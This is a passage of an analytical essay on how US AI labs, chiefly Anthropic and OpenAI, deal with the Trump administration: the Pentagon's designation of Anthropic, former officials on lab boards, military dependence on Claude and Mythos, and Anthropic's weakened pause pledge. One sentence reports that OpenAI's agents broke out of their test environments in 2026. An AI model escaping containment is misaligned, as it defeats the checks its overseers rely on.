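The labs and the Trump administration both want new data centres and an American lead over China, and most labs share the administration's wish for fewer state laws. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in October 2025 that the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. Amodei wrote at about the same time that he believed the two wanted the same thing. If he was right, much of what looks like an exchange may be each side doing what it already wanted.

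The evidence for a bargain would be stronger if officials treated similar labs differently according to how cooperative they were. Decisions about individual companies are therefore more useful evidence than the federal plan to block state laws, which would help every lab, including those that oppose it. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration* reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the plan "too blunt".

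| Company | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Donated to the inauguration and ended its US fact-checking programme in January 2025 | The FTC took its antitrust case against Meta to trial that April, and appealed after losing |
| xAI | Musk attacked Trump publicly in June 2025 | Trump threatened the contracts of Musk's companies, but the Pentagon gave xAI one in July |
| OpenAI | Its president donated $25 million, and it accepted limits on GPT-5.6 | The FTC included it in the 2026 probe |
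| Anthropic | Backed California's AI transparency law in September 2025 | The White House adviser David Sacks attacked it in October, and the Pentagon designated it in March 2026 after a contract dispute |
| Anthropic | Signed the accord in September 2026 | Michael said in November that it was still a supply-chain risk |

These cases show that cooperation did not reliably protect a company and that opposition did not always lead to punishment. They don't rule out a bargain, since OpenAI might have faced something worse without its donations and concessions, but they suggest that the labs cannot count on getting the treatment they hoped for in return. Under a well-run bargain, the administration would have rewarded Anthropic for signing the accord, yet seven weeks later it was still fighting the company in court.

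Anthropic's record is the best evidence that opposition can hurt a lab, though the record has an important complication. After the company supported the California law, Sacks accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the companies they govern, and his concern had some basis because big firms can often afford compliance better than small ones. Clark replied that Anthropic backed the state law only because Congress had not acted.

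Anthropic was punished months later, after it refused a contract term, so the policy dispute may have made officials less patient without causing the designation. In its S-1, the company warned investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It mentioned investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

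According to *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), the lab also said that regulators had used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less open competitors. If so, the most candid labs would take the greatest risk by agreeing to the Force's request to report incidents.

Such warnings are weak evidence of retaliation but better evidence of how Anthropic weighs the risk, since it told investors that it would probably continue its advocacy anyway. Lansing argues that this advocacy also serves the company by making it look trustworthy. Staying silent would therefore hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt a lab that does not sell itself on safety, and officials would have to offer Anthropic more to keep quiet.

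Better evidence would come from a lab that changed only its politics. If Anthropic stopped funding candidates who favour regulation, and the Pentagon then lifted the designation without the contract terms changing, shared interests could hardly explain the withdrawal. The FTC probe may provide another test if the commission finds similar conduct at several labs and acts only against those that have opposed the administration.

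## National security officials on lab boards, and lab people in government

Anthropic (2026) announced on 13 February that Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term, had joined its board. Two weeks later, Trump banned federal use of Claude. When Liddell joined, the company already had a council of former senators and security officials to advise it on government work. Labs appoint such people for their expertise and contacts, but critics worry that they also bring the state's priorities into the company.

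### Who has a vote

Paul Nakasone, a retired general, holds one of the most powerful of these positions. He ran US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, until early 2024, and joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee that June. OpenAI (2024) stressed his cybersecurity experience.

The committee could only make recommendations to the full board when OpenAI created it (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 the committee gained the authority to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns, so Nakasone has a say in when OpenAI releases its models.

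The committee had four members at that point. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined in September 2026, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. If the others have stayed and a simple majority decides, Nakasone's vote decides the outcome only when his four colleagues split two against two. If each of them independently had a 90 per cent chance of approving a release, they would split that way about 5 per cent of the time (6 × 0.9² × 0.1²). His arguments probably matter more than his vote, particularly on security.

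| Person | Government background | Position at the lab | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Headed the NSA and Cyber Command | OpenAI director and safety committee member | Votes, including on releases |
| Paul Christiano | Led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor | OpenAI Foundation director and safety committee member | Votes, including on releases |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff | Anthropic director | Votes |
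| Richard Fontaine | National Security Council, State Department | Anthropic trustee and council member | Helps elect directors, and advises |
| Ben Bernanke | Chaired the Federal Reserve | Anthropic trustee | Helps elect directors |
| Christopher Stubbs | Advises the government on defense through JASON, a group of scientists | Anthropic trustee | Helps elect directors |
| Ten other council members | Congress, the Pentagon, intelligence and other agencies | Anthropic advisory council | Advise only |

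Liddell is one of seven Anthropic directors, but he and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, are the only members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. None of the other directors is known for a career in government.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of its board but hold no shares in the company, which is meant to keep them independent of its investors (Anthropic, 2026). Fontaine spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, according to Anthropic. Stubbs joined the trust in October, and UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reported his membership of JASON.

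An official who hoped to steer Anthropic through its trustees would still have to deal with its founders, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that an earlier version of the rules let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.

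The advisory council has no such formal power. Anthropic (2025) announced its first 11 members that August and asked them to help find national security uses for its models and to deepen its partnerships with the government. Judging by their careers, five have Republican ties, five have Democratic ties, and one, Dave Luber, was a career civil servant who led cybersecurity at the NSA. Three served in the first Trump administration, including former acting defense secretary Patrick Shanahan. Two members advise the lab while also sitting on a commission that advises Congress on China.

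When Anthropic launched the council, Reuters found that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced one like it. Meta went further in one respect by giving a former official a management job. Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, joined Meta's board in April 2025 and became the company's president and vice chairman in January 2026.

Many former officials also work at the labs as staff. Joel Meyer, a former deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, runs Anthropic's business with federal civilian agencies, according to CSET's *Advisory Board*. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former member of the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, became an Anthropic trustee in January 2026 and later left the trust to lead the company's government relations (Anthropic). He has no vote on the board, but he probably deals with officials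 far more often than any trustee.

Security officials do not dominate recent board appointments. The two directors OpenAI added in July 2026 run banks. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) links their appointments to a possible stock-market listing.

### From the industry into government

People have also moved from AI companies and their investors into government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, began advising the White House on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 while remaining at his firm, Craft Ventures. He and the firm sold more than $200 million in crypto-related holdings, and the White House gave him waivers from the conflict-of-interest law for his remaining interests in crypto and AI. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held directly or through funds, at least 449 of them in companies with ties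 to AI. Sacks denied any conflict, and his spokeswoman said many of those companies were ordinary software companies.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI and xAI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, had been a managing director at Scale AI, which sells training data to labs and works for the Pentagon. His office was one of the two that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

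Elon Musk combined the two roles more fully than anyone else. He led the administration's cost-cutting effort until May 2025 while controlling xAI and SpaceX. The White House said he would step aside if a conflict arose, but his financial disclosure was confidential, so the public had little way to check whether he did.

In June 2025 the Army gave part-time commissions as reserve lieutenant colonels to four technology executives, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. Both kept their company jobs, and the Army said it would keep the officers away from projects that could benefit their employers. Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced its contract with OpenAI. Officials must have negotiated the contract well before the ceremony, so the timing proves little, even if it looks suspicious.

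### What the law restricts

Federal law restricts what former officials may do for a new employer more than it restricts which employer they join. They may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract or case that they worked on personally and substantially. For a year after leaving, senior officials may not contact their old agency to influence it on someone else's behalf, but they can advise colleagues who contact it instead. Retired three- and four-star officers may not lobby the Pentagon for two years. Nakasone's ban would have run until early 2026, but it didn't cover joining a company's board, and he joined OpenAI's a few months after he left the NSA.

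Another rule generally bars officials from taking pay from a contractor for a year after they awarded or managed a contract with it worth more than $10 million. The rule covers a programme manager who ran a lab's prototype contract but not an adviser who shaped general AI policy.

The main law for serving officials, section 208 of the federal criminal code, bars them from working personally and substantially on a particular matter that would affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, an outside employer or a company with which they are negotiating for a job. The official who appointed them can waive the rule if the interest is too small to be likely to affect their judgement. That official usually belongs to the same administration, as with Sacks's waivers, so the check is partly political. The rule doesn't cover loyalty to former colleagues or a general hope of working at a lab one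 day.

Delaware law, which applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, requires directors to act loyally and in good faith toward the company, and not to share its confidential information without permission. A director who approved a bad contract purely to please former colleagues in government would breach those duties.

A director who sincerely believed that helping the Pentagon served the public would be much harder to challenge. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. Anthropic describes that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, which both sides of the Pentagon dispute could claim to serve. In explaining why it created the trust, Anthropic acknowledged that its corporate form permits directors to weigh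 the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public.

Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, its directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director who sits on the board, could therefore vote to hold back a profitable model on security grounds without having to justify the lost revenue.

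### Information in both directions

A former official can tell a lab how an agency makes decisions and what worries its leaders without revealing any secrets. To confirm that this gives labs an advantage, researchers would have to find that labs with such directors act on government plans before they are public more often than other labs do. The June export order is weak evidence against such an advantage. Liddell had been on Anthropic's board for four months, yet the company had no system ready for checking its users' nationality. It may have had no warning that it would need one, or it may have expected to persuade the government.

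Such people may also be valued more for their contacts than for their expertise. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had previously worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue the lobbyists generated fell by 24 per cent. They still understood Congress as well as before, so clients had most likely been paying for access to the senator. If the same is true of labs, a well-connected adviser will lose much of their value when their contacts leave government.

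Directors could also pass information from the lab to the state, since they see plans for unreleased models and could mention them to former colleagues in government. It would be strong evidence of this if an official knew something about a model that the lab had shared only with its board. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic suggests that little useful information flowed this way, because officials misunderstood whether the company could alter or shut down a Claude model on Pentagon systems. A friendly director could have corrected that in one conversation, although hostile officials might not have believed the director.

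The government also has less need for informal sources now that CAISI tests models before release under formal agreements. The tests give officials better technical information than a director could pass on, and no director has to break a legal duty to provide it.

### Shared outlook and future jobs

A director who sees problems as the government does can change a lab's decisions without passing on any information. To confirm this, researchers would compare the lab's decisions before and after the appointment with those of similar labs that made no such appointment. They would also have to rule out that the lab chose a director who already shared its views.

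OpenAI's outlook apparently changed before Nakasone joined its board. The company had removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses five months earlier, in January 2024. He cannot have caused that decision, though he may have made it easier for the company to go further. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though it had a director and a trustee with government careers.

People with government experience differ in outlook. Christiano, for example, warned when he joined OpenAI's board that rapid AI progress could soon lead to a catastrophic loss of control, and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He is more likely to argue for delaying a model than for supplying it to the military sooner.

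Officials still in government might go easy on a lab that could later hire them, because labs can pay far more than agencies. To confirm this, researchers would need to find that officials were more lenient toward labs that later hired them than their colleagues were in similar cases.

Two studies made comparisons of this kind at other agencies and reached different results. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, especially in years when those firms were hiring. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) across 284 accounting cases. On balance, the lawyers who left for private law firms had pursued their cases more aggressively, though there was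 some evidence of leniency among those based in Washington.

The difference is probably that examiners can please a prospective employer by granting its patent, while trial lawyers impress one by winning cases. A CAISI tester who finds a serious flaw in a model is like the trial lawyer, since labs want to hire people who can find flaws. A purchasing official who could favour one lab's bid is more like the examiner.

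The hope of a future job gives labs some influence over officials, but it can also give the state influence over labs. A lab executive who wants a post in the administration has a personal reason to avoid a fight with it, even when the fight would benefit the company.

### Do connected boards win contracts?

Some buyers may trust a lab more because they recognise the people connected to it. When Nakasone joined OpenAI, Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) described the appointment as part of an effort to convince sceptics that the company took safety seriously. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted Anthropic's council as an attempt to lock in the company's position in the national security market. There would be evidence for this effect if buyers cited an appointment as a reason for their choice, or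 if contracts grew faster at labs that had made one.

The July 2025 awards provide little such evidence. Anthropic received its Pentagon contract a month before it announced the council, and Google received an equally large one even though its AI lab had no equivalent council.

Evidence from older industries is stronger. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) compared the federal contracts of S&P 500 companies before and after the 1994 election, when Republicans took both houses of Congress. Companies with board members who had held political posts under Republicans gained significantly more contracts, while those with board members who had held posts under Democrats lost contracts. The pattern remained after controls for industry and other company characteristics.

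This design is better than comparing connected firms with unconnected ones, because the boards were in place before the election changed the value of their connections. It cannot rule out every other explanation, since a Republican Congress might have preferred products that Republican-connected firms happened to sell. The result also suggests that connections can become a disadvantage, which is a good reason for Anthropic to recruit advisers from both parties.

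Investors evidently expect political connections to raise a company's value. *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2009) found that share prices rose by more than the market would predict when companies announced politically connected directors. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2014) studied Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointees from six administrations. It also found such rises, both when a company's people went to the Pentagon and when companies hired former officials.

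These results apply only partly to AI labs. Defense manufacturers may depend on the government for most of their sales, but Anthropic gets less than 1 per cent of its sales from the government. Any effect on contracts would therefore barely change a lab's value. If a well-connected appointment raised the value of a lab worth $1.4 trillion by 1 per cent, the increase would be $14 billion, or 70 times the $200 million ceiling of the Pentagon contract. Investors would have to be expecting something else, such as fewer export orders or friendlier regulation.

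The studies also measure only how companies benefit from the state. Those benefits could give the state more leverage, because a lab that wins more government work through its directors has more to lose by refusing officials' demands. But none of the studies tested whether connected firms gave in to such demands more often, so they cannot show that a general on the board makes a lab more obedient.

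### Expertise or influence

Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who revealed its mass surveillance programmes, called Nakasone's appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on Earth". He feared that OpenAI would help the agency spy on its users. No public evidence shows that Nakasone has passed user data to the NSA, which can use legal orders to get data without the help of a friendly board member.

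A more cautious version of the criticism, which is harder to answer, is that directors who have spent their careers in national security may treat military demand as normal and foreign competition as the main danger, so the board discusses how to serve the Pentagon without asking whether it should. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and the minutes would show only agreement. The critics would have a stronger case if labs with such directors had made larger concessions, but the record so far doesn't show this. Google and xAI also reached classified agreements with the Pentagon, while Anthropic, with its council and its well-connected trustees, insisted on keeping two restrictions.

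Defenders answer that labs need people who understand foreign intelligence services. OpenAI said Nakasone would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors" (Fortune, 2024). The threat is real because a spy who copies a model's weights gets the product of years of research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, identified 38 distinct ways to attack a lab and concluded that stopping the most capable states would require much stronger security than labs then had.

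That is a good argument for hiring Nakasone or Luber but a weaker one for hiring former senators, whose main asset is knowing how Washington works. It also doesn't fully explain why a security expert needs a board seat, since the lab could employ the same person as an adviser or manager. The best reason is that strong security is expensive and slows research, and a director has more authority than an employee to insist on it. Nakasone's presence on the board did not prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking out of their test environments in 2026, though his expertise is in stopping outside attackers rather than containing a company's own AI.

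Anthropic's experience suggests that well-connected people give a lab little protection once senior officials have decided to punish it. Hegseth threatened the company 11 days after Liddell joined its board, and neither Liddell nor the three council members who had served under Trump prevented the designation. They may have softened the dispute in private or helped keep the talks going until early March. But former officials can't bind their successors, and their contacts do little to resolve a disagreement over what the military may do with a model.

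## What the government depends on the labs for

Former officials on Anthropic's board could not protect it from the designation, but the Pentagon had a practical reason to hesitate. Claude was still the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems, so officials who excluded the company would have to rebuild their work around another model or do without one.

In the earlier model, officials carry out a threat when k, their cost of punishing the lab, is smaller than what they gain. When the punishment is exclusion, k has two main parts:

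k = s + d × m

Here s is the one-off cost of switching suppliers, d is what the government loses each month because the substitute is worse, and m is the number of months until the substitute catches up. Suppose switching costs $300 million and the government then loses $50 million a month for six months. Then k is $600 million. If the government has already installed a rival's model that is only two months behind, k falls to $100 million, and the lab should take the threat much more seriously.

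Needing a model can also make officials more aggressive, because they gain more by forcing the lab to supply it on their terms. In February Hegseth threatened both to exclude Anthropic and to invoke the Defense Production Act. The government's need for Claude made the threat of exclusion less credible, but not the threat to invoke the Act.

### Claude in military systems

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Defense and intelligence agencies then used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Harris and Cho.

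Much of this work ran through Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that organises intelligence and helps the military choose targets. Analysts used Maven to sort satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data to Claude and other models to identify possible targets, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some of Maven's prompts and workflows came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which Pentagon staff also used widely to write software. Removing Claude therefore meant redoing work done with it.

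The phase-out was harder because the United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth announced it, and the military used Claude in that war. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, also linked Claude to the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

### Seven months to remove it

The Pentagon's 180-day limit for removing Anthropic's technology covered even systems for nuclear weapons and missile defense, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, could grant exceptions, and only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative".

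On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the tools in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Military Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Some users were slow to switch because they expected a settlement. Others complied and went back to Microsoft Excel for searches they had done with Claude.

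The deadline passed on 1 September. Nine days later Emil Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved off Anthropic and that all of Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the work said the military had still been using Claude a week earlier, including in operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven.

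The two accounts of Maven contradict each other. Michael had an interest in making the switch look easy, while some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have preferred Claude. Even by his account, the Pentagon missed its own deadline. Freedom Bunker reported that when CNBC asked him in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not for "war activities", an answer that does not rule out other uses.

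Seven months is a long time to keep a supplier that officials had called an urgent security risk, but it is much shorter than Saunders's 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon's dependence slowed the removal but did not prevent it. The phase-out also lowered k, because the designation could hurt Anthropic's private business immediately, while analysts kept using Claude until they had a substitute.

Anthropic could do little about this because it could not switch off a model it had already delivered. A lab's main leverage over the government is that it can decline to supply the next model.

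### Mythos and the agencies that wanted it

Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and gave only selected organisations access, through Project Glasswing. By mid-April the White House was negotiating for access. Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

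Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was already using Anthropic's Mythos model. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* cites a June Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive cyber operations.

Judge Lin relied on this continuing interest when she ruled on the designation in August. She found that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract immediately after designating Anthropic, and that the government was still discussing Mythos for various sensitive uses. "None of that is consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur," she wrote.

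A cautious buyer could distrust a supplier's model in weapons and still use it to look for software flaws, because a programmer can check each flaw it reports. But the Financial Times reported that the NSA had let Anthropic's engineers into its hacking operations. If that is true, it is hard to reconcile with a serious fear of sabotage.

Civilian agencies waited longer for access to Mythos. The cybersecurity agency CISA had none in April (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). It received full access around 10 June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*), and by July it was reportedly scanning government code for flaws (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the slow adoption partly to the White House, which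 gave agencies no clear direction on how to get or use the model.

The early results explain the demand. Some organisations in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Booz Allen, a government contractor, said one analyst had used Mythos to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. These are the participants' own figures, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many they had fixed. By 1 December, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud.

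Agencies were also buying more of Anthropic's ordinary products. In September its head of public sector, Teresa Carlson, said that Mythos and Opus, another Claude model, would become available in classified environments, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reported that on 27 October the company announced a 40 per cent discount for government customers and estimated that it could save them $1 billion. If all of the saving comes from the discount, Anthropic expects them to use $2.5 billion of its services at list price. But they have no minimum spend, so they can leave easily.

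This demand protects Anthropic less than it might, because the officials who punish the company are often not the ones who need its models. The Pentagon's designation does not take Mythos away from CISA, so Michael has little reason to count CISA's needs in his k. The White House could weigh the harm to all agencies. But its April talks with Amodei were expected to lead to work with departments other than the Pentagon, and the designation stayed in place.

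### How long a lead lasts

Michael told Vincent that, even without the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model in an industry whose leader changes every month. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster. He was defending his own decision, so his account is weak evidence of the models' quality.

An unnamed official said that using Claude at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official mainly blamed GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect the model to their email, and a better model alone would not fix those limits.

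Jhallard estimated that the ranking of the top frontier labs changes within weeks, or even days, and that US labs were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones in early 2026. Even Anthropic's Mythos was not unique for long. By late June, 11 weeks after Anthropic announced it, officials considered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similar enough to restrict.

Removing Claude took much longer than a lab's lead in model quality usually lasts, so Anthropic's protection probably came more from the switching cost, s, than from the quality of its model. The Pentagon has now done most of the work of switching. With several suppliers approved for classified work, it can move tasks between them more easily, and OpenAI and Google can no longer count on being as hard to replace as Anthropic was.

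Officials can also fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. A supplier cannot withdraw a published model or remotely enforce limits on its use. These models can already handle much routine work, but they are poor substitutes for Mythos, as the government's July tests of Kimi K3 showed.

### Staff, investors and foreign customers

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, the programme behind today's Maven platform, and Google let the contract lapse. In late February 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to insist on Anthropic's two limits, but OpenAI still announced its Pentagon agreement on 27 February, and Google had one by 1 May.

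Another 38 employees of major AI companies filed a court brief warning that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Judge Lin cited the brief when she found that the actions would deter people from speaking. The government had not disputed that point, so the brief probably did not affect the outcome.

Resignations would worry a lab more than letters do, because only a few researchers have the skills that keep it at the frontier. They can change jobs easily, since California does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. But if they move to another American lab, the government still has access to their work. Foreign researchers may also need a visa to stay in the country.

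Investors give a lab some political protection. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, they fell close to their offer price before the market opened. Michael repeated on CNBC that day that the company was a supply-chain risk, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon complained that it was "maybe not the day" for the interview. The shares had already been falling, but Bannon's reaction suggests that attacking a listed company can annoy an official's own allies.

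A lab's failure would also hurt the companies that finance it and supply its computing power. In jhallard's thought experiment, the government has to guarantee a troubled lab's commitments to prevent wider losses. It gets more control in return, but it also has to cover losses caused by its own pressure on the lab.

Having many foreign customers gives a lab only limited protection against US government pressure. In June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and India's national cybersecurity agency later received access. US agencies cannot end this business by changing what they buy, but the Commerce Department can stop it with a letter, as it did with other Anthropic models in June. The Indian agency also limited itself to small tests because it did not want sensitive data on someone else's servers.

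### The limits of seizing a lab

If the government seized a lab, it would get the buildings, chips and model weights, but it could not make the researchers stay. Jhallard argues that much of their knowledge is unwritten, such as which experiments to trust and what to do when a training run disappoints. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each, but in early 2026 it had still not regained a place among the leading US labs.

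In the thought experiment, officials force the lab to retrain Claude, and the lab begins to decline without any open rebellion. Staff work more slowly and write more memos to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. The lab then loses three or four key people within a month and has to reorganise its research teams.

No government has tried this, so the scenario is only an informed guess. It may understate what a seizure would gain. As jhallard notes, officials could give the lab's data centres to a more cooperative competitor, which might put them to use within weeks. And if AI models take over more of the research, the weights will contain more of the know-how. For now, the risk of ending up with a weak lab gives officials a good reason not to seize one, but it does little to stop them from delaying a model or cancelling a contract.

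### Could a lab leave the country?

A lab unhappy with Washington might threaten to move abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a blog post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop such a move without asking Congress. To escape US pressure completely, a lab would have to move its chips, staff, money and models. Export rules let the government stop the chips from leaving, even if the lab is shipping them to itself. If the president declares an unusual threat from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him freeze assets and block dealings that involve a foreign interest. Violating either set of rules can lead to prison.

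A frontier lab would find it almost impossible to move abroad in secret. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, according to Redwood Research, while a frontier lab would need millions. A lab that abandoned its American assets would lose data centres, investors and bank accounts. The government could also press foreign chipmakers not to supply the lab, because they rely on American equipment and software.

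The strongest argument is about chips. Redwood Research found no good estimate of where each lab's computing power is located, but Anthropic gets much of its capacity from Amazon and Google. Those companies could not help it leave the United States without breaking the same rules. Opening a data centre or office abroad would change little. Google DeepMind, for example, is headquartered in London but has an American parent company.

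The emergency law is less certain to cover the models themselves. It exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A lab could argue that the exemption covers model weights too. But the Commerce Department could restrict the weights under export law instead, and its June order showed how quickly it can act.

These powers would not stop researchers from emigrating and starting a new lab. Redwood Research doubts they would remember enough to compete, whereas jhallard thinks a handful of people can determine which lab leads. Both may be right, because a new lab needs chips as well as expertise, and the US government controls access to most of the chips. So although researchers' knowledge makes a lab hard to seize, it isn't enough to rebuild the lab abroad.

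The government would probably want to use its powers to stop a lab from moving abroad. Trump wrote in February that the country didn't need or want Anthropic's technology, but in June his administration barred foreigners from using two of the company's models, including Fable 5. An administration that restricts the models this way is unlikely to let the company itself leave. A threat to leave therefore gives a lab little bargaining power, since both sides know that the attempt would probably fail and that the lab would lose its place at the frontier.

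### Which lab can refuse more?

Two hypothetical labs would each lose $500 million by complying with a government demand. Lab A has the best model and $100 million in government contracts. Lab B has $2 billion in government contracts and several rivals with equally good models. If the government punished either lab, that lab would lose $1 billion in private business on top of its government contracts.

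| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss if punished | $1.1 billion | $3 billion |
| Chance of punishment above which yielding pays | 45% | 17% |
| What the government loses by excluding it | The best model, until a rival catches up | Little beyond the cost of switching |
| What the government gains by delaying its next model | Possibly a lot, if no other model is as dangerous | Little, if similar models are already available |

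Lab A can more easily refuse when the government wants it to change its terms of use. It has less to lose, and officials are less likely to punish it because they would lose access to its model. Lab B can refuse safely only if officials need something from it other than its model, as they need SpaceX's rockets in any dispute with xAI.

Model release is different, because the best model may also be the most dangerous. Officials who fear what Lab A's new model could do in the wrong hands have a strong reason to delay it, but would achieve little by delaying Lab B's. Lab A's lead therefore gives it more freedom to decide what customers may do with its models, but less to decide when to release them. Its advantage on terms of use shrinks once a rival catches up, so Lab A should negotiate its contract limits while it is still ahead.

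## Effects on safety practice and research priorities

People often claim that the government influences which safeguards a lab considers and which projects it turns down. They can rarely document this, because outsiders learn much less about these decisions than about a changed contract clause or a postponed launch. The most disputed case is a change Anthropic made to its safety policy on 24 February 2026, three days before President Trump banned federal use of Claude.

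### The pledge to pause

Since 2023 Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old version set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level for which the company lacked the required safeguards, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

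Version 3.0 removed that general pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delaying a "highly capable" model, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risks. A highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year. Neither commitment applies in a close race against careless rivals. The company also added regular public risk reports and a list of nonbinding safety goals that it will grade itself on.

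Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its tests were ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but this did not prove they were dangerous. The second was that, in an "anti-regulatory political climate", Washington was not going to hold other labs to similar rules. The third was that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to CP24 (2026).

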